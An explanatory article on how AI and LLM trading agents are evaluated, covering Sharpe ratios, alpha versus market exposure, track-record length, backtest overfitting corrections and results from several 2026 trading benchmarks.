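# AI trading systems: learning from market outcomes, distorted evaluation and unverifiable performance claims

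## AI trading systems and the scores they are judged by

AI trading systems are programs that use machine learning to buy and sell financial assets, or to recommend trades to a person who places them. People mostly judge these systems by how much money they made over a given period, or would have made if they had traded then.

The newest group runs on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 studies found in literature searches up to the end of September 2026. In 80 of them, a system produced trades and the researchers measured their performance in a simulated or live market. Of these 80, 61 came from a search window that began in March 2026. The two searches can't be compared to measure how fast the field has grown, because the earlier one covered several databases, while the later one covered a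 single preprint server and used extra search terms.

### Traders, agents and advisers

Reinforcement-learning traders are the older design. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025) reviews 167 articles on the method and traces its use in finance to work by Moody and Saffell in 2001, who trained a program to trade well without first forecasting prices. A reinforcement-learning trader needs a state (what it observes), a set of actions and a reward.

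*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI trading system from J.P. Morgan. The system was given the last 60 days of returns on US stock-sector indices, its current holdings and some measures of market volatility. Each day it set portfolio weights between 0 and 1 that added up to 1, and received a reward based on return relative to risk. Its inputs and outputs were all numbers, and it gave no reasons for its choices.

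An LLM trading agent is a program that puts prices and news into a prompt, asks an LLM for orders, and sends those orders to a broker or a simulator. Some agents add a memory of past events, and others split the work among several copies of a model that act as analyst, trader and risk manager. The definition in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) also requires the agent to produce a written rationale with each trade. A reader can inspect that rationale, but it may not be the real cause of the order.

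Other models only give advice. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to act as a professional researcher and submit up to five suggestions to an investor. Advice has no profit or loss of its own, so scoring it requires a trading rule. Sun and colleagues bought the suggested stocks in proportion to company size and held them for ten days, and a different holding period would have changed the score.

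### One decision of an LLM trading agent

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a benchmark called rta-bench-1. Each agent starts with $100,000 and may hold at most 10 of 56 large US stocks. It decides once every five trading days, after the market closes.

1. **Data.** The program collects prices up to that close and the headlines published before it. Anything later waits for another day.
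2. **Prompt.** It writes these into a prompt with three parts: the state of the market, the agent's own portfolio, and a line for each stock with recent returns, technical indicators and up to three news stories.
3. **Order.** The model replies in a fixed format that software can parse. Each order names a stock, an action, a size and a short reason. An empty list means that the agent keeps what it has, and so does a reply that the program cannot parse.
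4. **Fill.** The simulator carries out the orders at the next morning's opening price. This is the fill, the price at which a trade really happens. It charges 5 basis points (a basis point, or bp, is a hundredth of a percentage point), plus a tenth of the overnight price gap, plus a term for the order's own effect on the price.
5. **Profit or loss.** The account's value then moves with the prices of what it holds.

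In a hypothetical trade, a stock closes at $50.00 and the model orders a purchase worth 10% of the account, or $10,000. The stock opens the next morning at $50.50, so the order buys 198 shares. The 1% gap makes the cost 15 bp, or about $15 (the price-effect term is tiny for an order this small). A week later the agent sells at $52.00 and pays another $5 in costs. The trade makes 198 × $1.50 = $297 before costs and about $277 after them. A carelessly built simulator that filled the order at the $50.00 close and charged no costs would have reported a $400 profit for the same decision.

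Each of these stages can change the final number. When a developer runs them together in one pipeline, it is hard to tell whether a gain came from better signals, looser risk limits or fills that no real market would have given. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a test platform, TradeArena, that logs observations, signals, decisions, orders, fills and portfolio state separately to address this.

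### Return, risk and what is left over

Suppose the same $100,000 account runs for a year. The table shows its quarterly returns alongside those of an index fund, which holds the whole market, and Treasury bills, the usual stand-in for a risk-free investment. The numbers are again invented.

| | Treasury bills | Index fund | Example account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | +1.0% | +7.0% | +11.5% |
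| Quarter 2 | +1.0% | −3.0% | −5.5% |
| Quarter 3 | +1.0% | +9.0% | +12.5% |
| Quarter 4 | +1.0% | −1.0% | −0.5% |
| Whole year | +4.1% | +12.0% | +17.9% |

The **return** is the change in value divided by the starting value. Quarterly returns compound, so the account ends the year at $100,000 × 1.115 × 0.945 × 1.125 × 0.995, or about $117,950.

The **benchmark return** is what a simple alternative earned over the same days. The account is 5.9 percentage points ahead of the index fund. The comparison depends heavily on which alternative is chosen. In the 2022 bear market in Wang's benchmark, a fund tracking the S&P 500 index lost 18.6%, while an equal holding of the 56 stocks lost 12.4%. An agent that lost 15% that year beat the index fund but trailed the equal holding.

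The **Sharpe ratio** sets return against risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns (how widely they scatter around their average):

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns

The account earned 3.5% a quarter above Treasury bills on average, with a standard deviation of 8.9%, so its quarterly Sharpe ratio is 0.39. Multiplying by the square root of 4, the number of quarters in a year, gives a yearly ratio of 0.79. The index fund's is 0.68, so the account's lead looks much smaller after adjusting for risk. Published ratios can be far higher. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) lists a system called TradingAgents with ratios between 5.60 and 8.21, which came from three months of 2024 in which the tested stocks rallied.

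**Exposure** is the part of a return that comes from holding the market or a known style of stock, and **alpha** is what remains. An analyst separates them by fitting a line through the quarterly returns:

account return − risk-free rate = alpha + beta × (market return − risk-free rate) + error

Beta measures how strongly the account moves with the market. In the example it is 1.5, so when the market beat Treasury bills by 2%, the account tended to beat them by about 3% from market exposure alone. In an average quarter the account earned 3.5% more than Treasury bills, of which 3.0% came from this exposure and 0.5% was alpha. An investor who borrowed at the Treasury-bill rate to hold 1.5 times their own money in the index fund would have made 15.7% over the year without picking any stocks.

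Alpha also depends on which exposures the analyst includes. Wang uses four: the market as a whole, small companies against large ones, growth stocks against the broad market, and recent winners against recent losers. Some of the example account's 0.5% might well come from one of these, and the alpha that looked like skill would then shrink again.

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the trades happened. A **backtest** simulates how a strategy would have traded over past data. A **live test** follows markets as they happen, with real money or with simulated money (paper trading). Sood and colleagues ran backtests in which their program moved through historical prices one day at a time, and they assumed trading cost nothing.

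A backtest also needs its data divided into **in-sample** data, which the developer used to build or choose the strategy, and **out-of-sample** data, which the developer kept apart to test it. Sood and colleagues cut their history into overlapping seven-year windows, with five years for training, one for checking the training and the last for the test. The label depends on how the developer used the data. If someone tried twenty prompts on the four quarters above and kept the one that made 17.9%, that figure is in-sample, even if the model never trained on any of those prices.

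### Verifiable outcomes and verified decisions

Much recent progress in LLMs has come from training on tasks where software can check the answer, mainly mathematics and programming. Markets seem like a natural next step because anyone can look up a closing price. Sun and colleagues describe market rewards as verifiable but inherently stochastic, meaning that chance plays a large part in them.

Consider what each check establishes. Software that checks a solution to an equation puts the number in and compares the two sides. If they match, the solution is right, and it'll still be right tomorrow. A lucky guess would pass too, but the guesser would at least hold a correct answer. With a trade, the check establishes that the price rose from $50.50 to $52.00. Whether buying was a good decision depends on what a trader could have known that morning and on all the other ways the week might have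 gone, and only one of those ways ever happened. Sun and colleagues write this as

r = r* + ξ

where r is the return, r* is the part that the reasoning justified and ξ is noise. Everyone can observe r to the cent. Nobody observes the other two.

A single trading outcome can be fully verifiable and still reveal little about skill. If one stock picker beats the market in 55% of weeks and another does so in 45%, someone who starts with no idea which of the two they are watching should, after one winning week, raise the probability that it is the better picker from 50% to only 55%.

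The price is enough to verify a trade's outcome, but verifying the decision behind it also requires a record of what information was available at the time. It then takes either many comparable decisions, so that the noise averages out, or a separate check of the reasoning.

In one experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model with market returns as its only reward and tested it on Chinese stocks from July to October 2025. It returned 37.6%, against 32.6% for the same model before training and 17.9% for the index. But a score for how well the evidence, the reasoning and the chosen stocks fitted together fell from 0.90 to 0.44 during training, a decline that someone looking only at the return would have missed. The exact numbers deserve some caution, because another LLM produced that score and four months is a short test. It's also possible to pick a good stock and explain it badly.

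### Where a reported result can go wrong

According to Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a backtest supports an investment claim only if outsiders can find out what information was available to the system, why the developer chose that version, and how its orders produced its returns.

A trading system's profit over a few months may come from luck or a rising market. A developer who tries many strategies and reports the best one has partly selected for luck. A simulator may give the system news before it was published, leave out companies that later failed, or fill orders at prices nobody could have got. An LLM's training data may cover the months used to test it.

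If trading returns serve as a training reward, the model also learns from the luck in them. Training on forecasts of events that later resolve avoids trading costs and fills, but each event still resolves only one way, whatever the right probability was. A profit score also leaves out risks that have not yet turned into losses and any rules the system broke to earn the profit. Testing in live markets keeps future information out, but each day happens only once, so the records stay short and nobody can rerun them. Outsiders often cannot check a published figure because the trades behind it are private. A record proves little if its owner could edit it or pick the scoring rule afterwards, even if every trade in it took place.

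### Who relies on the scores

Retail users have the least information for judging trading agents. Thousands of LLM agents already trade with their users' money, as Wang notes, citing *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a six-month record of two fleets of such agents. That paper also describes the best-known public contest, Alpha Arena, which gave six models $10,000 of real money each and publishes their profits and losses without detailed logs of how they operated. Someone choosing an agent from those results cannot tell whether it picks stocks well or its account has a beta of 1.5. Wang advises people who fund agents to ask for the alpha and the share of the account held in stocks.

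Banks and funds can run their own tests, as the J.P. Morgan group did, and they have the data to do it properly. Researchers use returns to decide which designs to pursue, which is risky when published tests cover different periods and stocks and treat costs differently. Nguyen and Pham warn that, for these reasons, the figures in their own table are not directly comparable.

Developers also depend on these scores when they use them as rewards to train models on market results. Training on a flawed score builds the flaw into the model, where it affects every decision the model makes. This is harder to reverse than a fund's misreading of a backtest, because the fund can withdraw its money later.

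## Luck and market exposure in a trading record

A trading record can be fully accurate and still be too short to separate skill from luck. A longer record slowly reduces the effect of luck, but not the effect of market exposure, which can keep an account profitable for years without skilled trading.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose an account beats Treasury bills by μ in an average year, and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of σ. After T years, the measured average will typically miss μ by about σ/√T, which is its standard error. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

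t = μ / (σ / √T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant once its t-statistic passes about 2, because an account with no edge would have a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 in only about one record in twenty. An account with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs (2 / 0.6)², or about 11, years of trading before its t-statistic averages 2. Even then, the t-statistic would fall below 2 about half the time. The account needs about 22 years for a four-in-five chance of passing 2.

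| Length of record | Yearly Sharpe ratio at which t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 50 trading days | 4.5 |
| 6 months | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 2.0 |
| 3 years | 1.2 |
| 11 years | 0.6 |

Recording the account's value every day instead of every month barely helps to tell skill from luck. There are more returns to average, but each one is smaller relative to its noise, and the two effects cancel.

Each run in Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, lasts about a year, so its yearly Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1 under the formula, and a 95% interval about 4 wide. When Wang resampled the daily returns of 26 runs, the median interval was 3.9 wide. A run with a measured ratio of 1.5 could have a true ratio from about −0.5 to 3.5.

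Passing the test doesn't establish skill either, because the test only compares an account's returns with those of Treasury bills, which market exposure alone can beat. TradingAgents, the system with Sharpe ratios between 5.60 and 8.21 over three months, would pass with t-statistics of 2.8 to 4.1.

### Skew and fat tails

The formula above assumes returns follow a bell curve. Many strategies instead make small, steady gains and occasionally lose a lot. Their returns have negative skew (the bad surprises are larger than the good ones) and fat tails (extreme returns are more common than under a bell curve). Both make a measured Sharpe ratio less certain.

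Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, introduced a correction called the probabilistic Sharpe ratio:

PSR(SR*) = Φ[ (SR − SR*) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) ]

Here n is the number of returns, SR is the measured Sharpe ratio and SR* is the threshold it must exceed. Both ratios are per period, so monthly returns require monthly ratios. For a normal distribution, skewness, γ₃, is 0 and kurtosis, γ₄, which measures the fatness of the tails, is 3. The function Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

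López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns, a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.59, skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2. If its returns had followed a bell curve, its probabilistic Sharpe ratio against a threshold of zero would be 0.982, above the usual cutoff of 0.95. With the fund's actual skewness and kurtosis, it is 0.913, below that cutoff. A third year with the same statistics would raise it to 0.953.

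A value of 0.95 means that a trader whose true ratio was only SR* would do at least this well in about 5% of records. The chance that this particular trader is skilled is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how rare skilled traders are.

Solving the same formula for n gives the minimum track record length:

MinTRL = 1 + [1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²] × [z / (SR − SR*)]²

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645, which is slightly less strict than t = 2 because the test is for luck in one direction only. The fund in the example needs about 35 monthly returns to reach that confidence, while a fund with the same ratio and bell-shaped returns needs about 15.

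The length of record needed depends even more on the threshold than on the shape of the returns. An index of equity hedge funds in López de Prado's slides has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.68. It takes 6.6 years of returns to establish that its true ratio is above zero, and 93 years to establish that it is above 0.5.

The correction is also less reliable for short records, because an analyst has to estimate skew and kurtosis from the same returns. If the rare large loss hasn't happened yet, the returns look harmless and the formula makes almost no correction.

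### Many small bets

These waiting times are so long partly because they treat the whole account as a single bet. An account that makes many independent bets builds up evidence much faster. Investors know this as the fundamental law of active management, which Richard Grinold set out in 1989:

information ratio ≈ information coefficient × √(independent bets per year)

The information ratio is like a Sharpe ratio, but measured against a benchmark instead of Treasury bills. The information coefficient is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. A stock picker who beats the market 55% of the time, with wins and losses of equal size, has an information coefficient of 0.1. With one bet a week, the information ratio is about 0.7, and reaching t = 2 takes 400 bets, or nearly eight years. With 20 independent bets a week, the ratio is about 3.2 and the same 400 bets take 20 weeks.

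Bets placed on the same day are rarely independent, though. If someone buys shares in 20 chipmakers on Monday and a government restricts chip exports on Tuesday, all 20 bets lose together. For N bets of equal size whose outcomes have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of bets is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). With 20 bets and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 3, and adding more bets with the same correlation could not raise it above about 3.3. Bets also overlap in time if an agent trades weekly but holds each stock for a month.

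Running many agents at once still tests them in only one market period. The two fleets of agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* had no edge in predicting the direction of prices, and the record showed no measurable difference in decision quality between frontier models. But all of those agents traded through the same six months, so differences might still emerge over several years.

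Waiting for several years is also a problem because markets change. López de Prado notes that the formulas still work if volatility varies or if one day's return is related to the next, as long as returns are stationary, meaning that their overall distribution stays the same over time. Wang's experiments with short selling (a bet that a stock will fall) illustrate how badly this condition can fail. Stocks that the agents shorted in 2022 trailed the S&P 500 by 1.1% over the next five trading days (t-statistic −3.2), while those they shorted in 2020 beat it by 2.2% (t-statistic 3.1). Someone who saw only one of those years would have drawn a confident conclusion that the other year contradicted.

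Developers also replace language models far more often than every 11 years. Once they change the model, they can no longer assume that the old record describes the new agent.

### Removing the market from the return

Wang extends the earlier one-factor regression to four factors and applies it to daily returns:

1. Take the account's return on each day and subtract the return on Treasury bills.
2. Calculate four factor returns for the same day. The market factor is an S&P 500 fund minus Treasury bills, the size factor is small companies minus that fund, and the growth factor is the Nasdaq 100 index minus that fund. The momentum factor ranks the benchmark's stocks by their returns from six months to one month earlier, and subtracts the worst third from the best third.
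3. Fit one equation to all the days: excess return = alpha + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + error.
4. Multiply each beta by the average return of its factor. This gives the part of the account's return that someone could have earned by holding the factors.
5. Divide alpha by its standard error to get its t-statistic. Wang uses a standard error that allows for errors on neighbouring days being related.

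The regression also removes much of the noise. In the invented example from the previous section, the account's quarterly returns had a standard deviation of 8.9%, but removing the market's effect left an error of only about 1.4%. The account's alpha of 0.5% a quarter had a standard error of about 0.8%, for a t-statistic of 0.66. If the account kept earning alpha at the same rate, the t-statistic would take about nine years to reach 2.

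A single beta for the whole period is an awkward measure of market exposure for an agent that moves in and out of the market. If the agent sells before a rebound, part of the missed gain lowers its alpha, even though its choice of stocks may have been fine.

### What rta-bench-1 found

Wang tested six models from four vendors in 91 runs over three periods of the US market. In some runs, the agents saw real stock names and dates. In the others, which Wang calls blind, software replaced these with aliases and day numbers. The table shows average returns for the blind runs in percent, with alpha in brackets in percent per year.

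| | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 (+3.5) | −3.7 (−3.0) | +0.9 (−8.4) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 (−1.6) | −8.4 (−8.9) | +13.7 (−9.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 (−1.2) | −5.3 (−1.0) | +16.9 (−2.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 (+1.8) | +0.4 (−0.5) | +25.4 (+3.6) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 (−3.2) | +1.4 (0.0) | +7.4 (−2.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 (−8.7) | −1.6 (+2.7) | +10.6 (+7.7) |
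| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |

All six models beat the S&P 500 fund in 2022, helped by how little they had invested. On an average day in that year's blind runs, they held only 44% of their money in stocks. Low exposure hurt their results in 2020. They held 69% in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

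None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79 in absolute value. In the median run, the exposures accounted for 78% of the return. Wang calculates this share from the absolute values of the return's components, so a run with 6 points from the market, −2 from growth and −2 of alpha would score 80% (8 of 10 points).

The lack of statistically significant runs is only weak evidence that the models lacked skill. A single run's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of roughly 14% or more would have been significant, and most professional investors would be very pleased with far less. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang's calculation allows for the similarity between runs of the same model in the same period, but the six models also shared each period's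 market, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

Wang tested stock picking separately by replacing the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. A run without skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the agents' runs averaged the 54th. If the 91 runs were independent, that average would have a standard error of about 3 percentile points, so luck could easily explain the difference.

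Across all 9,101 trades, the average gain relative to the S&P 500 over the next five days was −0.10%, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. The stocks the agents sold went on to beat the index by 0.32%. The agents tended to buy stocks with good news, but a stock's news score had almost no relation to its return over the following week.

Wang also found that two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run per model would mostly reflect luck.

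A test of different prompts shows how this could mislead a developer. In a pilot with three models and a shorter list of nine stocks and index funds, adding four risk rules to the prompt improved the return in 8 of 9 comparisons, by 7.3 points on average. Most of the gain came from how much the agents had invested and when, and only about 1 point came from which stocks they held. When Wang repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Luna and two seeds per period, the same rules lowered the return by 7.5 points, with an interval from −23.1 to +6.2.

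These findings apply to small and mid-size models that made one decision a week, choosing among 56 of the largest US companies. In the main test they could not sell short, and they worked from prices and public headlines (plus company filings in 2026), without research tools or a long memory. The three Claude models were run with only one seed per period, and Llama made at most 20 trades in any run. Wang also maintains the software package behind the benchmark. Anyone can recompute a run's scores from its record, but outsiders can't download the headlines because they are licensed.

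Weekly trading could miss the few moments when an agent's reading of the news would be profitable. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested five models at two such moments: just before 598 earnings announcements, and after 409 stock price falls of 3% or more on bad news. Before earnings, a rule that bought every time made an average profit of 18.1 bp after costs, nearly all of which came from 2020, and most of the agents' trades copied that rule. After the falls, buying every fallen stock beat the average of the 56 stocks by 0.94% over 20 days. A Gemini-based agent bought 96% of the fallen stocks, and no agent's selection did better than buying them all.

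### Larger models on Chinese stocks

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten larger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its benchmark, KTD-Fin, covers the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI300 index over 548 trading days, from January 2024 to April 2026. The agents traded daily and could use six research tools, but saw only prices and trading volumes, with names and dates hidden.

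The researchers split returns by a different method. On each day, they fitted an equation across all the stocks in the index:

stock return = common return + sum of (style exposure × style return) + residual

There are nine styles, such as momentum and volatility, and each day's exposures come from earlier data. Weighting the residuals by the agent's holdings gives its selection alpha. Unlike a single beta, this method can track an agent that moves in and out of the market, because the weights change every day.

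Five of the ten agents beat the index's return of 36.9%, and Qwen3.6-Plus led with 85.3%. But the common market return contributed 30 to 43 percentage points to each agent's return, and styles contributed another 12 to 29. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had positive selection alpha, at +0.2 points, and Kimi K2.6 had the lowest, at −77.8. GPT-5.5 came second on return but sixth on alpha, at −14.9 points.

Zhu and colleagues don't report standard errors for these alphas. Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-Plus differ by only 0.9 points over more than two years, which is too small a gap to rank one above the other. The bottom four agents' losses of 38 to 78 points are harder to explain as bad luck. Those agents also traded the most, and at the benchmark's fees the most active of them would have paid about 10% of its account a year.

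The two benchmarks differ in country, models and method, but both attribute most of the agents' profits to market exposure. KTD-Fin's findings make it less likely that rta-bench-1's result only reflects weak models. Neither benchmark gave its agents live web search, which professional users might expect them to have.

### Results that do show alpha

In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) gave a model live web search and have had it rate about 1,000 large US stocks every trading day since April 2025. A portfolio of the 20 highest-rated stocks, bought at the next morning's opening price and replaced a day later, gained about 50% in nine months, while the index gained 26%. After adjusting for six factors, they report a statistically significant alpha of 18.4 basis points a day (t = 2.46). They estimate trading costs at less than a tenth of that alpha.

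This is the best evidence of stock-picking skill among these studies, because the model made its predictions before the outcomes existed. The size of the alpha is very uncertain, though. The t-statistic implies a 95% interval from about 4 to 33 bp a day, or roughly 9% to 83% a year. The study contains about 155,000 predictions, but the alpha estimate comes from one portfolio's daily returns over nine months. If the top 20 stocks shared a theme that the six factors miss, gains from that theme would also count as alpha.

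The alpha also shrinks quickly in portfolios that extend beyond the top-rated group, and the lowest-rated stocks did no worse than the market. Chen and Pu suggest that good news is clearer online, while companies and social media blur the bad news. That is plausible, but chance could also produce a pattern that appears at only one end of the ranking. Chen and Pu are still collecting predictions, which should help to settle the question. If the alpha is real and stays the same size, its t-statistic should be about 4 after two years.

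Agents may also be more useful for inventing trading signals than for placing trades. *Beyond Prompting* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents generate factors, which are rules for ranking stocks. Two of these factors had alphas with t-statistics of 4.74 and 4.37 after controlling for six standard factors, while others had no significant alpha. Such a system can easily generate many candidates, and with enough worthless candidates, a few will have high t-statistics by luck. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) presents a correction for this, but it requires knowing how many candidates the developer tried.

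## Choosing the best of many backtests

Developers of trading systems usually test many versions of a strategy, varying the prompts, models, signals and holding periods, and report the one that did best. A strategy chosen this way partly fits accidents in the past data and tends to perform worse later, a problem researchers call backtest overfitting.

### Why the best score is high

Over five years, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy typically differs from its true value of zero by about 0.45, the 1/√T error from the previous section. Such a strategy has only about a 2% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2, but if a developer tests 100 unrelated ones, there is a 90% chance that at least one will reach it.

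The correction by Bailey and López de Prado starts from the expected maximum. This is the score that the best strategy would reach on average if the developer could repeat the whole search many times and no strategy had any skill:

expected maximum ≈ √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here N is the number of trials, V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With 100 trials, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 2.33 and 2.68, and their weighted average is 2.53. Over five years, luck alone gives the Sharpe ratios of worthless strategies a standard deviation of 0.447, so the best of 100 has an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.53 × 0.447, or about 1.13.

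| Unrelated worthless strategies | Standard deviations above zero | Expected best ratio over one year | Expected best ratio over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.6 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 2.5 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.3 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 3.9 | 1.73 |

Most of the inflation from choosing the best backtest comes from the first few trials. The invented account from the first section had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.79. If its developer had tried 20 unrelated, worthless prompts on that year, the best would have had an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.9.

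*Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) presents an online tool that demonstrates how choosing the best of many backtests can mislead. The tool generates a random walk, a series of prices that nobody can predict, and searches for the version of a simple strategy that would have made the most money on it. It then tests that version on a second random walk, where in most runs it does poorly.

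### Correcting the winner's score

The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio with the expected maximum as its threshold. Suppose a developer tests 100 strategies over five years and the best has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5. If returns are normally distributed, its probabilistic Sharpe ratio is above 0.999 with a threshold of zero. With the expected maximum of 1.13 as the threshold, it is Φ((1.5 − 1.13) / 0.447), or about 0.80, below the usual cutoff of 0.95.

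Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, correct the p-value instead. A p-value is the chance that a worthless strategy would do at least this well. If p is the p-value for a single test, the chance that at least one of N unrelated worthless strategies would do this well is:

adjusted p-value = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.40 when adjusted for ten tests. Harvey and Liu also convert the adjusted p-value back into a Sharpe ratio. In their example, a strategy's ratio of 0.75 over 20 years falls to 0.32 if the strategy was the best of 200 tested. They argue that the common practice of halving every backtest's Sharpe ratio penalizes very strong results too much and marginal ones too little.

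These two corrections can lead to different conclusions. To reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95, the best of the 100 strategies in the example needs a Sharpe ratio of about 1.87, which is 1.645 standard errors above the expected maximum. If all 100 strategies were worthless, the best would reach 1.87 by luck in fewer than one search in 500. A strategy can therefore have a deflated Sharpe ratio below 0.95 even when luck would rarely have produced the same result.

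### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, ask a different question: if the developer had picked the winner using only half the data, how would it have done on the other half? Their method, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, answers this for many different halves:

1. **Table.** Put the returns of all N trials into a table, with a row for each day and a column for each trial.
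2. **Blocks.** Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, usually 16. With four years of data, each block covers a quarter.
3. **Splits.** Choose eight blocks as the in-sample half and leave the other eight as the out-of-sample half. There are 12,870 ways to do this, and the method uses all of them.
4. **In-sample winner.** For each split, find the trial with the highest Sharpe ratio in the in-sample half.
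5. **Out-of-sample rank.** Rank all the trials on the other half, with 1 for the worst and N for the best. Divide the winner's rank by N + 1 to get its relative rank, ω.
6. **Result.** The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which ω is at most one half. Bailey and colleagues write this condition as ln(ω / (1 − ω)) ≤ 0.

If all the trials are worthless and unrelated, the winner's rank in the other half is random, so PBO averages about 0.5. A good selection process should bring it close to 0.

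Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on about four years of random prices, varying the entry day, holding period, loss limit and direction. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which would look highly significant if it were the only trial, but the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best ratio was 1.54 and PBO fell to 13%.

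One paper suggests rejecting strategies with a probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) above 5%, which is hard to meet with a short history. In its simulations, one strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2 and the other 99 had a ratio of 0. With 1,000 days of data, PBO was between 10% and 20%, so the cutoff would have rejected a selection process that usually found the right strategy. With 2,000 days, PBO was at most 4%.

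### How agents add trials

According to *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), most financial analysts and academics rarely reported how many configurations they had tried. LLM agents make the number even harder to know, because they can propose, backtest and revise a strategy dozens of times before the user sees anything. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gencay, 2026), a search through 100 candidates took between 28 and 80 minutes and cost about $2 with GPT-4.1 or $7 with Claude Sonnet 5. Repeating the search with a new prompt adds another 100 trials.

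People can also run several trials without realizing they are searching. FinMem, an LLM trading agent that Yu, Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, can be set to be risk-seeking, risk-averse, or to switch between the two depending on recent results. A developer who runs all three settings over the test period and chooses the one with the highest return has turned the test period into in-sample data. Even if the three settings were unrelated and had no skill, the best of them would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 over six months.

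In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) built a system that records every backtest its agent runs. The agent could combine only approved signals and rules, such as momentum or trading volume, and each backtest included trading costs. GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading 453 US stocks. The system recorded 102 trials, made up of the 99 valid proposals and three other strategies. The agent saw results only for 2017 to 2021, and Gencay kept 2022 to 2025 for the final test.

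The best strategy used a momentum indicator and trading volume to trade against recent price moves. The table compares it with the best strategy from a second search, which used Claude Sonnet 5, and with holding all the stocks in equal amounts.

| | Sharpe ratio 2017–2021 | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio 2022–2025 | Return 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy by GPT-4.1 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.18 | +4.7% |
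| Best strategy by Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.44 | 0.18 | −0.33 | −29% |
| Buy-and-hold | 1.15 | – | 0.60 | +40.8% |

For GPT-4.1's strategy, the expected maximum was 1.21. The formula gives Φ((1.69 − 1.21) / 0.447), or 0.86, so Gencay did not certify the strategy. Its weak result over four later years seems to support that decision, but that is a short test. The 95% interval for the later ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14, so the strategy could still have had a moderate edge.

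Harvey and Liu's formula would have given the opposite result. A ratio of 1.69 over five years has an adjusted p-value of about 0.016 after 102 unrelated tests, which is below 0.05. Luck in the search may therefore not fully explain the original result. Another possible explanation is the list of stocks. Gencay took it from recent years, so it leaves out most companies that had disappeared. A strategy that buys fallen stocks looks better on such a list because many of the stocks that never recovered are missing. Gencay acknowledges that the list makes active strategies in general look better than they are.

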